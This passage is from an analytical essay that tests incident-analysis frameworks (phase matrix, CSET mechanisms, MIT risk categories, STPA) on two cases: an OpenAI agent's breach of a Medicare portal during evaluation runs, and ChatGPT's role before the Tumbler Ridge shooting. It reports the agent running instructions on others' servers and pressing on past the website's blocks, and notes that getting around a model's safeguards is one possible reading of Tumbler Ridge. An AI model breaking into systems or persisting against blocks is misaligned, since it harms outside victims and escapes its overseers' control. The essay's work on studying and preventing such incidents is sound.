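The alleged advice from safety staff also changes the earlier argument about false alarms. The monitoring software in that example flagged 99 real attackers and about a million innocent users. If human reviewers then passed on 90 of the attackers and one in a thousand of the innocent users, the police would get about 1,090 names, about one in 12 of them an attacker's. The police could work through that list, but reviewers would first have to read a million people's private conversations. If OpenAI's staff had already picked out this user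 and recommended a warning, the company could not defend its silence by saying that she was one of a huge number of flagged users.

Post-event measures can do much less here than in the Medicare case, where an agency could close a hole in a website, because they cannot reverse a death. The province wants money for a new school and mental health care, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. The province says OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it promised after Altman's apologies, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Such reforms might still protect other people.

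### Sorting the same incidents by cause

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, lists six ways AI causes harm. Three are intentional: a developer designs a system to do harm, a user misuses it, or someone attacks the system itself. The other three are unintentional: the system makes an error, the people supervising it fail to correct it, or a working system has bad side effects where someone uses it. Hoffmann based the list on more than 200 entries in the AI Incident Database and then checked it against a random sample of 200.

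Tumbler Ridge is a case of misuse, and perhaps also of an attack on the system, a category that includes getting around a model's safeguards. The Medicare breach is harder to classify. "AI failure" is the closest label because nobody wanted the break-in, but Hoffmann defines it as an error, a malfunction, a loss of performance or biased output. The agent may have been doing its research task capably, in a way its developer did not want. Failed human oversight may also apply.

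These labels help people choose remedies, because stopping a malicious user requires different measures from fixing an unreliable model. They are less helpful for understanding the months after a breach. Hoffmann traces a "chain of harm" from a system's deployment to the harm, so an analyst could classify the Medicare case correctly and miss the late email. Hoffmann does address repair, recommending that organisations let people challenge an AI system's decisions and have a human review them.

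MIT's AI Risk Repository, which began as a collection of 777 risks from 43 earlier classifications, sorts risks by cause. It records whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether they did so intentionally, and whether the harm arose before or after deployment. The last category, called "timing", refers to the life of the AI system, not the phases of an incident.

Tumbler Ridge would count as human, intentional and post-deployment, as would a fraudster's email. For the Medicare breach, the entity is an AI, but the intent and timing are debatable. The agent kept looking for a way in, so its actions were intentional in one sense, even though no human intended them. The timing is arguably pre-deployment, because OpenAI found the breach while reviewing training and evaluation runs, but the AI Incident Database lists OpenAI as the agent's deployer. The "pre-deployment" label is still useful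 as a reminder that a model can harm outsiders before its release.

### Following control and feedback

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) comes from safety engineering. Its users treat an accident as a failure of control, and look at people and organisations as well as machines. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon adapted it to AI in *From Silos to Systems* (2024).

The analysis has four steps. First, analysts decide which losses they want to prevent and which conditions could lead to them. Second, they draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. Third, they look for actions that would be dangerous to take, to omit or to take at the wrong time. Fourth, they work out how each case could happen.

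In the Medicare case, the loss is the privacy of government files, and one dangerous condition is that the agent can run instructions on other people's servers. OpenAI's staff control the agent, and the agent acts on the website. The website's blocks were feedback. The agent received this feedback and carried on, but it seems that nobody at OpenAI acted on it until a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" almost two months later. An analyst would therefore look for a way to get that feedback to a person during the run. The email is another unsafe action because it was sent late.

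The same method shows a weakness in the ban at Tumbler Ridge. Banning an account removes a dangerous person's access, but it also stops the company from seeing what that person does next. If she returns under another name, reviewers may see a new user with no history. So if the company bans someone without warning anyone else, everyone can end up knowing less about the danger than before.

STPA explains why people failed to act better than the phases do. But its results depend on where analysts draw the boundary of the system. If they include only OpenAI and its users, they may never consider police or gun storage. The evidence for STPA is also thin. Rismani and colleagues applied it to three AI systems themselves and had four people try an early draft of their guide. This shows that people can use STPA on AI, but not that they find more hazards with it than with a simpler method.

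| Method | Medicare portal | Tumbler Ridge | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three phases | Slow detection, late notice, a flaw left open | Eight months in which someone could have stepped in | Why people failed to act |
| CSET's six mechanisms | AI failure, perhaps with failed oversight | Misuse, perhaps with an attack on safeguards | What happens after the harm |
| MIT's causal categories | An AI caused it, arguably before deployment | A person caused it deliberately, after deployment | Most of what is particular to the incident |
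| STPA | Blocks that did not prompt anyone to stop the run | A ban that cut off the company's view of the user | Anything outside the boundary the analyst drew |

### What the phases are good for

The matrix is useful because it helps people look for remedies in places they might otherwise skip. For AI, these are mostly in the lower two rows: limits on what an agent can touch, a quick way to shut it off, notice to victims, a change to the model that works like a recall, and an investigation report that outsiders can read. The matrix turned up no fact about either incident that a careful reader of the news would have missed. For example, 83 days was obviously a long time to wait for an email.

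A simple formula shows why those rows deserve attention:

expected harm = number of runs × chance of a harmful event per run × average harm per event

Suppose a developer runs its agents a billion times a year, 200 of those runs end in a break-in, and each break-in costs the victim $50,000. The yearly harm is $10 million. Halving the number of break-ins saves $5 million, and so does halving the damage from each one. Doing both cuts the yearly harm to $2.5 million. A developer that works only on making its model better behaved overlooks ways to limit the damage from each break-in, which may be cheaper.

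This reasoning works best when victims can recover. In a shooting, a faster response may save some of the wounded, but most opportunities to reduce the harm come before the first shot.

The best method also depends on the task. CSET's mechanisms are the better choice for counting incidents by type, and STPA is the better choice for an engineer who wants to know why a warning had no effect. The three phases suit a meeting where people from several organisations have an hour to decide what to fix, because anyone can understand "before, during and after" without training.

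### Where the phases fit badly

Some harm doesn't happen at a clear moment. Hoffmann describes an algorithm in Arkansas that decided how many hours of home care disabled people received. It drastically cut many people's hours although their needs had not changed, and errors affected more than 19% of those on the programme. Neither the state agency nor the company that supplied the software found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to look. Each cut could count as an event, but the damage came from week after week of missing care. The harm was still going on while people complained and went to court, actions that belong in the post-event row.

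Chicago's gunshot detectors are even harder to fit into the three phases. The police department began using them in 2016, and officers were soon answering about 70 of their alerts a day. As a result, officers reached emergency callers more slowly and were less likely to make an arrest. This could happen without any malfunction, and nobody could tell which late arrivals the detectors had caused. Analysts would do better to compare response times before and after the city installed the system than to look for a single event.

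A completed matrix describes only the last attack, so analysts dealing with malicious users would have to go through it again for each new safety measure and ask what a determined person would do next.

AI also has no equivalent of energy, which Haddon treated as the cause of nearly all injuries. His theory explains the wounds at Tumbler Ridge, because bullets carry mechanical energy, but it can't explain what ChatGPT contributed. In the Medicare case, nobody was physically injured. The nearest substitute for energy is access, meaning what the agent could read, change or run. Engineers can reduce access, contain it or put it behind a barrier, as they can with energy, so several of Haddon's ten strategies still make sense. But De Haven could calculate the force on a falling body and compare it with what people survive, whereas access has no unit, and permission to read a file may be harmless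 in one task and disastrous in another.

### Incidents without a denominator

Crash researchers divide deaths by miles driven, but AI researchers usually have only a count of incidents, with no measure of use to divide it by. The AI Incident Database held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, drawn from 5,499 reports, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Nobody knows how many uses of AI those incidents came from.

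Suppose the number of chatbot incidents rises from 100 to 200 in a year while the number of conversations triples. News coverage would focus on the doubling, although the risk per conversation had fallen by a third. Without knowing the number of conversations, no one could distinguish this from a year in which chatbots became more dangerous.

The numerator is unreliable too. Hoffmann warns that the database over-represents attention-grabbing cases because it depends on journalists. In the random sample, 89 of 200 incidents involved an AI failure, but that doesn't mean failures cause 45% of all AI harm. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), which used the database to study who gets hurt and who responds, gives a similar warning about its own counts. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, examined how well two popular incident trackers reveal risks to workers. Such harm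 is easy to miss. When Starbucks introduced scheduling software, for example, staff got unpredictable hours and incomes, a serious problem for them but not an obvious news story.

Researchers also leave out some of what matters for responsibility. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, records whether each harm came from a system's intended use or from misuse. Its coders were instructed not to judge whether the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, because that is a legal question. This probably makes the coding more consistent. But foreseeability decided *Larsen*, so the study's count of misuse can't show how much of it a careful developer should have expected.

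Some of the missing denominators do exist. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching billions of runs, so it knows at least roughly how many there were. If it published that total and the number of runs in which an agent tried to get past a block, outsiders could calculate the rate of such attempts and see whether it was falling. Knowing how many attempts succeeded would help them tell whether agents were behaving better or websites were better defended. Crash researchers make a similar distinction when they compare crashes per mile with deaths per crash.

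Governments are beginning to ask for more reporting of AI incidents. One of 18 recommendations that Australia accepted in November 2026 is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the planned regulator could also penalise companies that do not "rapidly" report cybersecurity incidents. Hoffmann also recommends mandatory reporting, partly because it could gather details about the AI system that journalists rarely get.

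The phases suggest that a report form should record when the harmful action began and ended, when the company noticed, when it told the victims, and when somebody fixed the problem. The form should also record how many times the system had run. Reported incidents would almost certainly rise in the first year of a law requiring these reports, simply because companies had started to count them, and it would be a mistake to read that rise as a decline in safety.

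Australia published its recommendations but not the full review, apparently for reasons of national security. That may be justified, but it means other agencies can't learn from the details the way engineers learned from Cornell's crash records.

### How to find out whether it helps

A trial comparing teams with and without the matrix would be easier to run on AI incidents than on car crashes. It should also include teams that use STPA, because a comparison with unaided teams alone might show only that any structured method helps.

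Each team would choose five measures within a fixed budget. The researchers could withhold later incidents of a similar kind from the teams, then ask experts whether each team's measures would have prevented or reduced them. The experts would not know which method each team had used. Counting ideas would be a poor way to score the teams, because people given a table with twelve empty cells tend to write something in every one.

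For AI agents, the researchers could also build a copy of a website like the Medicare portal and run the same agent against it 10,000 times with each team's measures in place. They could then count the break-ins, the files taken and the minutes until a person got an alert. The copy would not show how a government agency handles an email, so they would need a separate exercise to test notice and repair, with real staff on both sides.

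The matrix would pass the test if teams using it prevented more harm for the same money than teams without it. If they did better only on notice and repair, a one-page checklist on those two subjects would work just as well.
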